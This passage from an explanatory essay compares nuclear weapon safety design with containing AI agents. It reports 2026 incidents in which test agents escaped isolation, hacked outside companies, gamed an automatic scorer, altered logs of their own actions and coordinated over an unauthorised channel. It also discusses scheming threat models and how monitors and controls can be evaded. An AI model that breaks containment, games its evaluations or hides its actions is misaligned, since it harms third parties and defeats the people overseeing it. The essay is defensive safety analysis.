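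In a common version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A password leak that would be disastrous but almost never happens by accident might score 10 × 1 × 5, or 50. A crash of the test system might score 3 × 9 × 2, or 54, so the team would deal with the crash first. But a scheming model would choose the leak, so if the model may be hostile, it is better to leave out the frequency score. The leak then scores 50 and the crash 6. The list of failures is useful whether or not the model is hostile.

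### Choosing the threat model

A threat model is a statement of what might cause the forbidden event and what that cause can do. The steps below combine the nuclear division of work with Shlegeris's comparison, though neither source presents them this way.

1. Take one forbidden event and list everything that could cause it, including mistakes, outsiders, employees and the model.
2. For each cause, ask whether it can choose when and how to act. A failing disk cannot, so a probability is the right measure. For a cause that can choose, estimate what it knows, how many tries it gets and how soon someone would notice.
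3. Remove a cause only if there is evidence against it. A developer that cannot rule out scheming should keep the model on the list, even if it thinks scheming unlikely.
4. Choose safeguards for the causes that remain, then check whether any safeguard makes another threat worse. The Department of Energy requires this check for nuclear weapons and wants a record of the trade-offs.

For the coding agent, the fourth step might expose a conflict over whether it should see the system's logs. Hiding them would make it harder for a scheming model to learn how the monitor works, but also harder for the agent to help repair an ordinary fault. The company might let the agent see only the logs for the service it is repairing.

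A company that plans only for accidents will probably test the agent on ordinary work, see very few failures and conclude that it is safe. Those tests would miss a scheming model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. A company that plans only for outsiders may defend its network well against intruders and then give the agent a password to everything inside.

A company that treats the model exactly like a human employee may make the subtler mistake of asking a second copy to review the first one's work, as it would ask a colleague, even though both copies may have the same hidden aim. A company that treats the model like a corrupted chip may look for signs of tampering, but a model that nobody has altered since training can still be scheming.

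A company can also be too suspicious. If it treats every fault as sabotage, its engineers will investigate motives instead of repairing ordinary bugs. When OpenAI's agent tried to kill every process it had permission to end, the company could limit the agent's permissions without first settling whether it meant harm. That limit would help against a mistake, an outsider's planted instruction or a scheming model.

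## Isolating the dangerous part of a nuclear weapon

Limiting the coding agent's permissions blocks a route to harm, whatever the cause. Weapon designers take a similar approach to accidents. They cannot predict what a crash or fire will do to all of a weapon's wiring, so they put the few parts that can produce a nuclear explosion behind a barrier and focus on what could get through it.

The goal is assured safety, which Donnell defines as isolating the critical parts from any energy that could set them off until the weapon has become permanently unable to work. An accident can therefore end safely if the barrier holds, or if it fails only after the accident has destroyed something the weapon needs to detonate.

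### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Isolation means keeping dangerous energy out of a sealed space called the exclusion region, which contains the parts essential to a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) points out that a perfect barrier around this space would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to fire it. Designers therefore build a switch, called the strong link, into the barrier. It blocks energy until it receives the right signal, and it has to survive shock, vibration and fire up to specified levels.

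Incompatibility means that nothing an accident is likely to produce should work as an arming or firing signal. This depends partly on the kind of energy the signal uses. Wolfgang's example is 440-volt, three-phase electricity, which designers should avoid because it is a common commercial supply. Many of the old ready/safe switches broke this rule because they ran on the same 28 volts as much of the aircraft. Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through equipment malfunction or human error. An unusual form of energy also helps with leaks. Every barrier lets a little energy through, and designers can work out how much is tolerable once they know which kind is dangerous.

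Incompatibility also applies to information. A strong link opens only when it receives a unique signal, a pattern that shows human intent and that an accident is very unlikely to produce.

Inoperability means the weapon loses its ability to work before the barrier gives way. Early bombs were inoperable whenever the core was out. A sealed weapon can work from the day it leaves the factory, so the accident itself has to disable it. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that is needed for detonation and fails early and permanently in an accident. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the heat damages the steel head.

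### The signal that opens a strong link

A strong link is a mechanical combination lock. Motors or solenoids drive it, and because an ordinary voltage can run them, designers put a pattern checker between the drive and the switch. In most models the checker accepts a sequence of 24 steps, each either A or B. A correct step moves the mechanism forward by one position. A wrong step jams it, and no later signal can move it forward or return it to the start.

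In *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, Spray and Cooper (1992) compare this to a maze in which the traveller cannot turn back, so a single wrong choice leads to a dead end. If each step were independent and equally likely to be A or B, an accident would have a (1/2)^24 chance, or about one in 17 million, of producing the correct 24-step sequence.

But accidents do not produce As and Bs like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the designers had chosen 23 As followed by one B, a damaged circuit that produced an A 23 times out of 24 on average would have about a 1.6% chance of generating that pattern. A strictly alternating pattern would be worse, because a live wire swinging between two contacts could reproduce it exactly.

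Designers therefore use 12 steps of each kind. If the steps are independent, a circuit that favours either kind is less likely to produce this pattern than a fair coin is. Designers also balance the four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) as evenly as they can, and exclude long runs and obvious repetition. Using 24 steps leaves a margin for unnoticed weaknesses in the pattern.

One early strong link could reset itself after a mistake, because the military wanted to be able to reverse the process after starting it. A fault could then cause repeated attempts. The designers assumed these might continue for 30 days, so they gave that model 47 steps.

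Because of the unique signal, the cables and computers between the crew's controls and the strong link can burn, short-circuit or send nonsense without making the weapon unsafe, so engineers don't have to prove how they would behave in a crash. This holds only if they carry the pattern one step at a time and never store it. If an aircraft's computer held the whole sequence, a single fault might send all of it. For the same reason, Spray and Cooper recommend a different, simple pattern for tests and training, in case some part of the system captures the signal and still holds it when a live weapon is connected.

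The figure of one in 17 million leaves out other ways a strong link can fail in an accident. Cooper (2002) explains in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* that energy may also bypass the switch electrically, or a blow may defeat it mechanically. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident has a one in 10 million chance of producing the signal, a three in 10,000 chance of bypassing the switch electrically and a two in 10,000 chance of defeating it mechanically. The total is about five in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the hardware, so a longer signal pattern would make almost no difference.

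Sandia's engineers judged that no single device could meet the Walske criterion of one in a million per accident. They use two strong links with unrelated patterns and aim for each to fail less than once in a thousand accidents. The chance of both failing is then less than one in a million, but only if the links fail independently.

### Following a signal into the weapon

Wolfgang explains the arrangement with a notional warhead that does not represent any real design. When the proper authority orders its use, signals from the missile enter through an opening in the outer shell. They pass through an ordinary on/off safety switch and then through two strong links in series. Each of the three devices has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a signal through prematurely.

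After the last strong link, the signals reach the weak link, which Wolfgang draws as an ice cream bar. The weapon can arm and detonate only if all three switches have opened and the weak link is intact and working. In storage and routine handling, all three switches stay shut, and if they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is one in a billion.

Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes a similar layout in a real warhead, the W76-1, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles. The warhead's launch accelerometer closes a set of circuits only if the missile accelerates as it should. Two strong links then open internal shutters, one electrical and one magnetic, and energy from a battery charges the capacitor that fires the detonators. The engineers use mechanical parts because these behave predictably in an accident. But the electrical strong link alone has 250 pieces, and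 a fault in it could turn the weapon into a dud, so the always/never problem remains.

In Wolfgang's second case, a vehicle carrying the warhead has an accident that brings down a power line. He assumes that the damage has bypassed the ordinary safety switch, so current from the line reaches the strong links. The current has plenty of energy but does not carry the patterns that unlock them, so both stay locked. Nothing has heated the weak link, so it is still intact and gives no protection. All the protection comes from the two strong links, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing.

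This case assumes that the current cannot jump across a locked switch. The first strong links were sets of electrical contacts, which Plummer and Greenwood say a high enough voltage might bridge. A later design instead passes the energy through a transformer, and almost none can cross until the strong link moves small magnetic pieces into place between the transformer's two halves.

The third case adds a fuel fire to the power line. At first the strong links hold, as before. As they heat up, nobody can predict how likely they are to stay locked, and eventually they will fail. By then the ice cream bar, which the weapon needs in order to fire, has melted. Current from the power line may get past both strong links, but it cannot fire the weapon.

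Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race, and the weak link has to fail first. If the strong links failed first, current could enter a working weapon until the weak link failed too. The weak link's failure also has to be permanent. If it stopped working only while hot, it might recover as the wreckage cooled, with the strong links already ruined and the power line still live.

### Why the weak link depends on a melting point

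Donnell requires safety features to be passive because an active one, such as a heat sensor that disconnects the detonators, would need its circuits to work in the middle of a fire. The tests in the "burned board room" showed how badly circuits behave there. He bases the weak link instead on what he calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as a material's melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength.

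The usual weak link is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Designers make it from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature, and a melted capacitor cannot store energy. It fails this way whether the heat comes from jet fuel or missile propellant, even if nobody foresaw the fire.

In Donnell's illustration, the capacitor fails at 300 °F (about 150 °C) and the strong link at 1,100 °F (about 590 °C). His worst case is a fire from one direction, which could heat the strong link more than the capacitor. With those figures, the strong link would fail first only if it were about 440 °C hotter than the capacitor.

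The gap protects the weapon only if the two parts heat up roughly together, so a weak link is best placed right beside its strong link. In the first generation, according to Plummer and Greenwood, the capacitor was sometimes too far away, and a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link before the capacitor failed. A later design solved the problem by combining the parts. Its strong link holds a small explosive pellet out of line with the detonator and the main charge, and the pellet is the weak link.

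A weak link also protects only against the kind of damage that makes it fail. If an impact crushes the strong links without heating anything, a capacitor with a low melting point will not help. To guard against this, designers need strong links that withstand the impact, or another essential part that the impact is sure to break.

### The probability of loss of assured safety

The failure temperature varies from one capacitor to the next and from one strong link to the next, so an unusually tough weak link might outlast an unusually poor strong link. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2004) calculates how likely this is. With one link of each kind, the probability of loss of assured safety is the chance that the strong link fails while the weak link still works.

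When the strong link fails before the weak link, the weapon is no longer guaranteed to be safe, but it will detonate only if suitable energy then reaches the firing circuit. The probability of this failure is therefore not the same as the probability of a nuclear explosion.

If the two failure times are independent, the formula is

> P = ∫ f(t) × R(t) dt

where f(t) is the strong link's failure density at time t and R(t) is the probability that the weak link still works at that time. The strong link's chance of failing in a very short interval dt is f(t) dt. Multiplying this by R(t) gives the chance that it fails in that interval with the weak link still intact, and the integral adds up these chances over the whole fire.

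In an invented example, the weak link is equally likely to fail at any temperature between 200 and 300 °C, and the strong link at any temperature between 280 and 480 °C. If both heat equally, they reach each temperature at the same moment, so temperature can replace time in the formula. The strong link can fail first only between 280 and 300 °C, where the ranges overlap. The strong link's failure density is 1/200 per degree, and the chance that the weak link still works at temperature T is (300 − T)/100.

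> P = ∫ from 280 to 300 of (1/200) × (300 − T)/100 dT = 0.01

The result is 1%, which is easy to check without calculus. One weak link in five survives to 280 °C. These links fail at 290 °C on average, and the strong link has an average 5% chance of having failed before they do. The chance that the strong link fails first is therefore one fifth of 5%, or 1%.

Suppose the fire keeps the strong link 40 °C hotter than the weak link. The strong link then fails when the weak link is between 240 and 440 °C. The overlap grows from 20 degrees to 60, and the probability rises ninefold, to 9%, because in this example it is proportional to the square of the overlap. A modest difference in heating can therefore undo much of the protection.

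Helton and his co-authors work through a similar example. Their weak link fails between 200 and 600 °C and heats at 2 °C a minute, while their strong link fails between 500 and 1,000 °C and heats at 2.1 °C a minute. The probability of loss is 3.7%. It would be 2.5% if both links heated at the same rate, so a 5% difference in the heating rate increases the risk by almost half.

### Adding a second strong link

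Suppose the weapon in the invented example has two strong links, and both must fail before current can get in. All three links, including the weak link, are heated equally, and each strong link has a 1% chance of failing before the weak link. The chance that both do is about 0.067%, or one in 1,500. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is too low.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer because both strong links are compared with the same weak link. If one strong link fails before the weak link, the weak link probably has an unusually high failure temperature, so the other strong link is more likely to fail before it too. In this example, the second strong link's chance of doing so rises from 1% to about 6.7%, even though the three failure temperatures are independent.

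Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems*, use a simpler version to check their calculations. If one weak link and one strong link have identical failure properties, the strong link fails first half the time. With two such strong links, the weak link outlasts both a third of the time, because each of the three parts is equally likely to last the longest. Multiplying one half by one half would wrongly give a quarter.

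A second weak link would also reduce the risk. If the weapon in the invented example needed both weak links to work, the failure of either one would disable it, and the probability would fall from 0.067% to about 0.007%. Plummer and Greenwood consider it desirable for each strong link to have its own weak link, but report that designers could not always provide one, partly for lack of space. A second weak link also adds a part that must work when the authorities order the weapon to fire.

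Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry point out that the calculation works for fire, pressure or any other condition that can make a link fail, and that different links can fail for different reasons. But someone still has to supply the failure times, which depend on how the accident heats or squeezes each part.

All the results in the invented example are far above the limit of one in a million. Wolfgang says the weak link meets that limit in his notional fire, but he gives no failure temperatures that could be used to calculate the probability. A real design needs a much wider gap between the links, like the one in Donnell's illustration.

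When the gap is wide, the calculated probability depends heavily on the shape of the assumed curves. If the strong link's range began at 310 °C instead of 280 °C, the formula would give a probability of exactly zero for equal heating, which is not credible. A bell curve would give a small positive probability, but one based on the curve's extreme tails, where there is little or no data. The 2013 report describes serious errors in important analyses caused by bell curves whose tails extended into physically impossible values. A gap of several hundred degrees is therefore better evidence of safety than a very small calculated probability.

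### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Before 1968, analysts tried to calculate the chance of an accidental detonation with large tables of probabilities and increasingly elaborate computer models. The models relied on untested assumptions about soldered joints and short circuits and covered only one kind of damage at a time.

Real accidents combine several kinds of damage. Wolfgang notes that the bombs in the burning B-58 in Indiana went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Donnell's rule is to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all happen in one accident, at once or in the worst possible order. A list of scenarios quickly becomes unmanageable, because ten kinds of damage, taken three at a time in every order, make 720 sequences, and each kind can also vary in strength.

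Designing to the three principles reduces the work because engineers no longer have to predict what happens outside the barrier. They can assume that any signal may reach a strong link, then show that the link will stay locked. They also have fewer parts to study, since safety depends on the barrier, the strong links and the weak links. Even an unforeseen accident has to get past those parts, and heat that ruins the strong links should already have melted a weak link.

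A less violent accident can be more dangerous than a more violent one. A fire that engulfs the whole weapon should destroy the weak link quickly, whereas a smaller flame that heats the strong link might leave the weak link intact. A designer who tested only the largest fires could miss this danger.

The principles set out what a safe design must achieve, but designers still have to imagine some of the accidents that could defeat it. The first strong links were in the firing unit, and the cables from there to the detonators have to pass through the barrier around the nuclear explosive. Engineers thought of several accidents that could expose those cables to stray energy, which would then bypass the strong links. This was one reason for moving a strong link to the detonator itself.

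### What the scheme leaves out

The barrier guards against an accidental nuclear explosion, but not against every serious accident. Strong links in the firing circuit would not have prevented the contamination at Palomares, because the impact set off the conventional explosive directly. Donnell lists separate requirements for the spread of nuclear material and for what happens if the explosive goes off at a single point. In 2011, when he wrote, no design requirement covered an accident that set off the explosive at several points at once, although designers had to evaluate the possibility.

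The numerical limits also apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. Donnell asks whether engineers have paid enough attention to what happens after launch, for instance if a missile goes off course.

A larger omission is an attacker with time and knowledge. According to Spray and Cooper, the pattern of a unique signal is usually fixed and unclassified. That is reasonable for a safety device, since keeping the pattern secret would make no difference in a fire. But a person might look it up, and the jamming mechanism stops only wrong guesses. An attacker would also have no reason to heat the weapon, so the weak link would stay intact.

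For this reason, weapons need use control as well as strong and weak links. A permissive action link, like a strong link, is a lock that opens for a particular sequence, but its code has to be secret.

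## Containing an AI agent in software

An AI agent that may be hostile needs both kinds of lock, because it can do harm by accident, as a damaged circuit can, and it can also look up a code or ask someone for it. The three principles of weapon safety have near equivalents in software. For isolation, the developer limits which networks, files and machines the agent can reach. For incompatibility, the developer requires approvals signed with a key that the agent does not hold. For inoperability, the developer withdraws the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems) or builds those systems to stop when a check fails. Developers took these measures from computer security, not weapon design, so the matches may be only partial.

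### Limits on what the agent can reach

A company could run its coding agent on a separate machine whose network blocks every connection except those on a short list, such as the one to the code repository. It could also give the agent an account that can only edit files in that repository. If the agent tried to send a password to an address not on the list, the network would block the message, whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

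The barrier in a weapon keeps energy away from the dangerous part, but the barrier around an agent has to keep the dangerous part in, which is harder because the company must find and close every exit. A closer copy of the exclusion region would surround the things the agent could damage, such as the live service and the password store, and treat anything the agent sends the way a weapon's barrier treats stray electricity. The company would then have only a few entrances to study. But it can't build such a barrier around other companies' systems, so it also needs the one around the agent.

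An agent can also do damage inside a system it is supposed to use. CoSAI, an industry coalition, describes a gym reservation agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying every action to the person who asked for it and the thing it affects. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never get more authority than the first.

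A strong link has to let arming energy through at most once in a weapon's life, but the barrier around a working agent has to open many times a day. If one in ten of the company's million daily actions crosses the barrier, it opens 100,000 times a day. A filter that wrongly let through one crossing in a million would then fail about every ten days.

Companies also have reasons to keep widening the openings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes routinely giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because it makes developers more productive. The company would have refused that access a year earlier. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. The expected damage can therefore still rise. It would double, for example, if failures became ten times rarer but each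 did twenty times as much damage.

### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026 four large developers disclosed that their models had escaped from a test into another company's systems. The largest case was at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

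OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations identified about 1,200 agents, which had sent about 70,000 messages over an unauthorised channel. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). One of its teams had already seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much that mattered.

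The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The most serious incident exposed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that a model had published, and the model then got into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

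Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its AI models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) gives few details of the damage, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

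Smaller developers have the same problem. In late October a security researcher's AI tool left its test environment and copied customers' contact details and support conversations from WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS noticed the breach five days after the first confirmed access. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said he had deleted the data.

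These barriers failed in different ways. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the test machines had an open internet connection by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access. OpenAI's barrier was in place, but its agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to get past it. One contractor, Irregular, worked on the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so those three cases are weaker evidence of how common such mistakes are than three unrelated cases would be.

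A check before each run would catch an open connection. The test machine tries to reach a few outside addresses, and the run does not start if any of them answers. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. The check would not have helped OpenAI, because an ordinary attempt to connect would have failed and the run would have started anyway.

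OpenAI's case is therefore the more worrying one for isolation. The test environment had one deliberate opening, which let models install the software they needed, and that opening was enough to defeat the isolation. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Agents in everyday use have many more openings. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, points out that separately run personal agents share email, chat and documents, and harmful instructions could spread through these from one agent to the next.

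### What the agents were trying to do

None of these cases shows that a model was scheming, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were doing the hacking exercise they had been assigned, and mostly treated the real systems they found as part of it. But the oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest stopped. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and at the time of the disclosure it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

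The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. The agents were trying to pass a test in which some tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating, and then spent most of their effort trying to make the cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. According to METR and Redwood Research, that goal was also the main reason for the attack, because the agents expected Hugging Face to hold information about how the scorer worked. Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions.

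The agents combined an unintended aim with concealment, as a scheming model would, but they were aiming for a better result on one test and hiding mostly from a program. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some agents came across the shared plans and refused to join in. The agents' activity was also conspicuous, which a scheming model would have good reason to avoid, and on 4 July it crashed one of OpenAI's own services.

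The investigation covered only one week, and METR itself thinks such incidents need deeper study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity.

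OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off many of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. If the companies are right, the incidents are better evidence about how well containment works with few other safeguards to back it up than about how often released products would do this.

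### Approvals the agent cannot forge

A unique signal protects against accidents, but not against an agent that can look up the pattern. A digital signature instead depends on a secret key. An engineer holds the key, and a program combines it with the exact text of a proposed change to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, forging a signature in a typical modern scheme is about as hard as guessing one number out of 2^128. At a billion guesses a second, trying every number would take about 10^22 years.

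For the coding agent, the procedure might work like this.

1. The agent sends its proposed change to a separate server, where it can no longer edit it.
2. The server shows the change to an engineer.
3. The engineer signs it with a key stored on a small device that never reveals the key.
4. The release system checks the signature against the exact text of the change and refuses anything that does not match.

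A signature on a change is better than a unique signal in one respect. It is useless for any other change, so it does no harm if the agent keeps a copy. A weapon uses the same signal every time, so designers don't allow any computer along the way to store it.

The analogy fails because an agent, unlike a short circuit in a weapon, can ask for a genuine signature and write a plausible explanation of why a harmful change should be approved. It may also find a key that someone has left where it can read it. OpenAI's agents, for example, collected credentials that the owners had exposed on the public internet. The company therefore has to keep checking that the agent does not hold the key.

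An approval also has to come from outside the agents. In July one OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, and its written reasoning shows that it recognised this as unauthorised. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A signature check would have rejected the message, but only if the action had to pass through a system that made the check. Hugging Face had no reason to make its servers check for OpenAI's approval.

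### Cutting off access

A weak link in a nuclear weapon works because the heat that ruins the strong links also melts it. But a break-in doesn't disable a password, so the agent can keep misusing it until a person or a program notices and revokes it.

Containment therefore depends on whether the company notices an escape attempt and cuts off access before the agent gets past its barrier. Suppose the agent needs ten hours on average to get out, and the company needs one hour on average to stop it. If the chance of each event stays constant over time, the agent gets out first about 9% of the time. A more capable agent that needed only one hour would get out first half the time. In a nuclear weapon, a hotter fire melts the weak link sooner, but a more capable agent does not make the company respond faster, and a scheming one could slow the response by hiding its attempt.

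OpenAI was far too slow to catch its agents. They regained internet access on 8 July, and the alarm that led to their discovery came on 19 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. With the company's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, that would have been early enough. But OpenAI made this estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The rule also relies on people, and OpenAI says fully automatic shutdown for severe cases is still a goal.

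The shut-off also has to be permanent. On 5 July OpenAI's security team started to fix part of the problem by removing exposed credentials, and it later rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. An agent that loses one password can look for another, whereas a weapon can't replace a melted capacitor. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. This is closer to a weak link, although people had to do it, and anyone with the encryption key could undo it.

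Developers can design a system so that a failure shuts off an agent's access. For example, a company can issue credentials that expire after ten minutes and have a separate system renew them only while its checks succeed. If that system crashes or loses contact, the credentials expire without anyone having to act. An agent making ten requests a second could still make 6,000 before its credentials expired, or 600 if they lasted one minute. If the checking system were down 0.1% of the time, the agents would also lose about a minute and a half of work a day.

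However, the connection covers only some failures. An agent that disabled the checking system would lose its access, but one that fooled the system would keep getting new credentials. A capacitor reliably fails when it gets hot enough, and nothing in software yet gives a developer that kind of certainty.

### Safeguards that rely on physics

A machine with no network cable or radio comes closest, because the software inside cannot connect to the internet, however capable it is. OpenAI blocked internet access when it resumed training after its second pause, Business Standard reported. That is a weaker version, because it depends on software working as intended. A one-way link, another physical measure, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so data can travel in but not out.

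The closest software equivalent of inoperability is to encrypt data and destroy every copy of the key. Recovering the data would then require guessing the key from a range of numbers like the one above. Cutting the electricity also stops a model with certainty on the machines that lose power, but a copy elsewhere would keep running.

Even these measures depend on people, since someone can plug in a cable or keep a spare key. They also make an agent much less useful. A coding agent on an unconnected machine can't install new software or repair a live fault. Someone has to transfer its work to other machines by hand, and at three minutes for each of 200 daily changes, that would take ten hours a day. The changes would then run on connected machines, so isolation would stop the agent from connecting to other systems itself but would not make its code any safer.

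Developers have already run into these drawbacks. OpenAI said its first controls after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant expense and delays. Anthropic notes that hacking tests are more realistic with internet access, and wants a wider discussion of how to weigh this against the danger. For tests of the most capable models, the events of 2026 are a strong reason to give up that realism. A company whose agent repairs its live service can't isolate the agent, because it has to be connected to do the work.

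### Small guards around a large model

Where physical separation costs too much, a developer can at least rely on only a small amount of software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general argument for this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. When a failure would be serious, engineers may need good reason to believe it will happen no more than, say, once in a million demands. Testing alone can't justify that much confidence, so they also need to understand how the system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque.

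They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs. Engineers already do something similar when they use bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical equipment. Donnell's rules for nuclear weapons similarly tell designers to minimise the number of features that safety depends on.

The release system in the signature procedure is a guard of this kind. It checks only whether a valid signature matches the change. Its core might be a few hundred lines long, which two engineers could read in an afternoon. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly discuss AI as unreliable rather than hostile, but a short program also helps against a scheming model because it leaves less room for mistakes that the model could exploit.

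But such a guard can't detect a hidden flaw in a change, so it will release a flawed change that an engineer has signed. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard needs AI to locate other vehicles. They propose building guards in layers, with a simpler guard for each one that uses AI, down to one that conventional engineering can assure.

A simple guard at the lowest layer works better for cars than for code. In a car, it could enforce a speed limit or a minimum distance, both of which do a lot to prevent crashes. No measurement that simple separates harmless code from harmful code. A simple guard can control where a program runs and what it connects to, but it cannot be used to determine the program's purpose.

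Simple guards are therefore best suited to the agent's "never" statement, provided that it names events a small program can recognise, such as an unsigned release or a connection to an address not on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that catching faults depends on well-defined requirements. Only a person or another model can decide whether a change is harmful, because the reviewer has to understand the change.

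## Having actions checked by people or by other models

A reviewer who understands an AI agent's work well enough to judge it may be as dangerous as the agent. The American military has the same problem with people. Technicians have to open nuclear weapons and missile crews have to be able to launch them, and any of these people could misuse their access. The military therefore has people check each other, keeps codes away from those who hold the weapons, and screens everyone involved.

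### Two people at a time

The two-person rule requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised actions in the task, so a guard who could not tell which cable the technician should connect would not count.

The best-known example is the launch of a Minuteman, an American land-based missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a crew of two at Delta One, a Cold War launch control centre, would have launched one.

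1. A coded order arrives over the loudspeaker. The officers check it against codes from a locked box and have to agree that it is genuine.
2. They unlock a small red safe and each take one of the two launch keys inside.
3. The commander reads out the launch codes, and the deputy verifies and repeats each character.
4. They turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
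5. The missiles launch only after a second "vote" arrives from another control centre or from an aircraft.

Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes a similar procedure for today's Minuteman III, which the crew must first enable with a code. A single crew cannot launch alone. The procedure also protects the "always" half of the requirement, because other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch.

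The officers check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise, and nobody has to approve the president's decision. The Air Force discharged one officer, Major Harold Hering, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Comparing two authentication codes is easy to do reliably. Reviewing an AI agent's work is harder, and closer to the second technician's job, because no such code shows whether a change to a program is safe.

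Two loyal people can also break a rule together when the shortcut suits them both. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports two cases in one year in which launch officers left the blast door of their control centre open while one of them slept. The rules allow one officer to nap only if the door is shut. Neither case involved disloyalty, but having a second officer present did not prevent the violation.

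### Codes held somewhere else

The two-person rule fails if both people are disloyal, or if attackers seize the weapon. A permissive action link is meant to work even then, because the people with the weapon do not have the code. According to the Department of Defense, bomber and submarine crews also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) explains that a permissive action link needs two different codes at about the same time, so that no individual can arm the weapon alone. The first electromechanical versions used four digits, which allow 10,000 combinations. Later ones use six or twelve digits and lock after a limited number of wrong tries. If a six-digit version allowed five tries, someone guessing at random would have a five in a million chance of opening it, however fast they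 guessed.

The military resisted these locks for years because it feared that a malfunction would disable weapons in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the Air Force's bomber and missile command had the same worry about Minuteman codes and set them all to eight zeros. He said that until 1977 a checklist told crews to confirm this setting. The Air Force has told Congress that nobody ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection, because everyone who might misuse a missile knew the code.

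An engineer's signing key does the same job for a coding agent, provided that the agent cannot get hold of it.

### Screening the people

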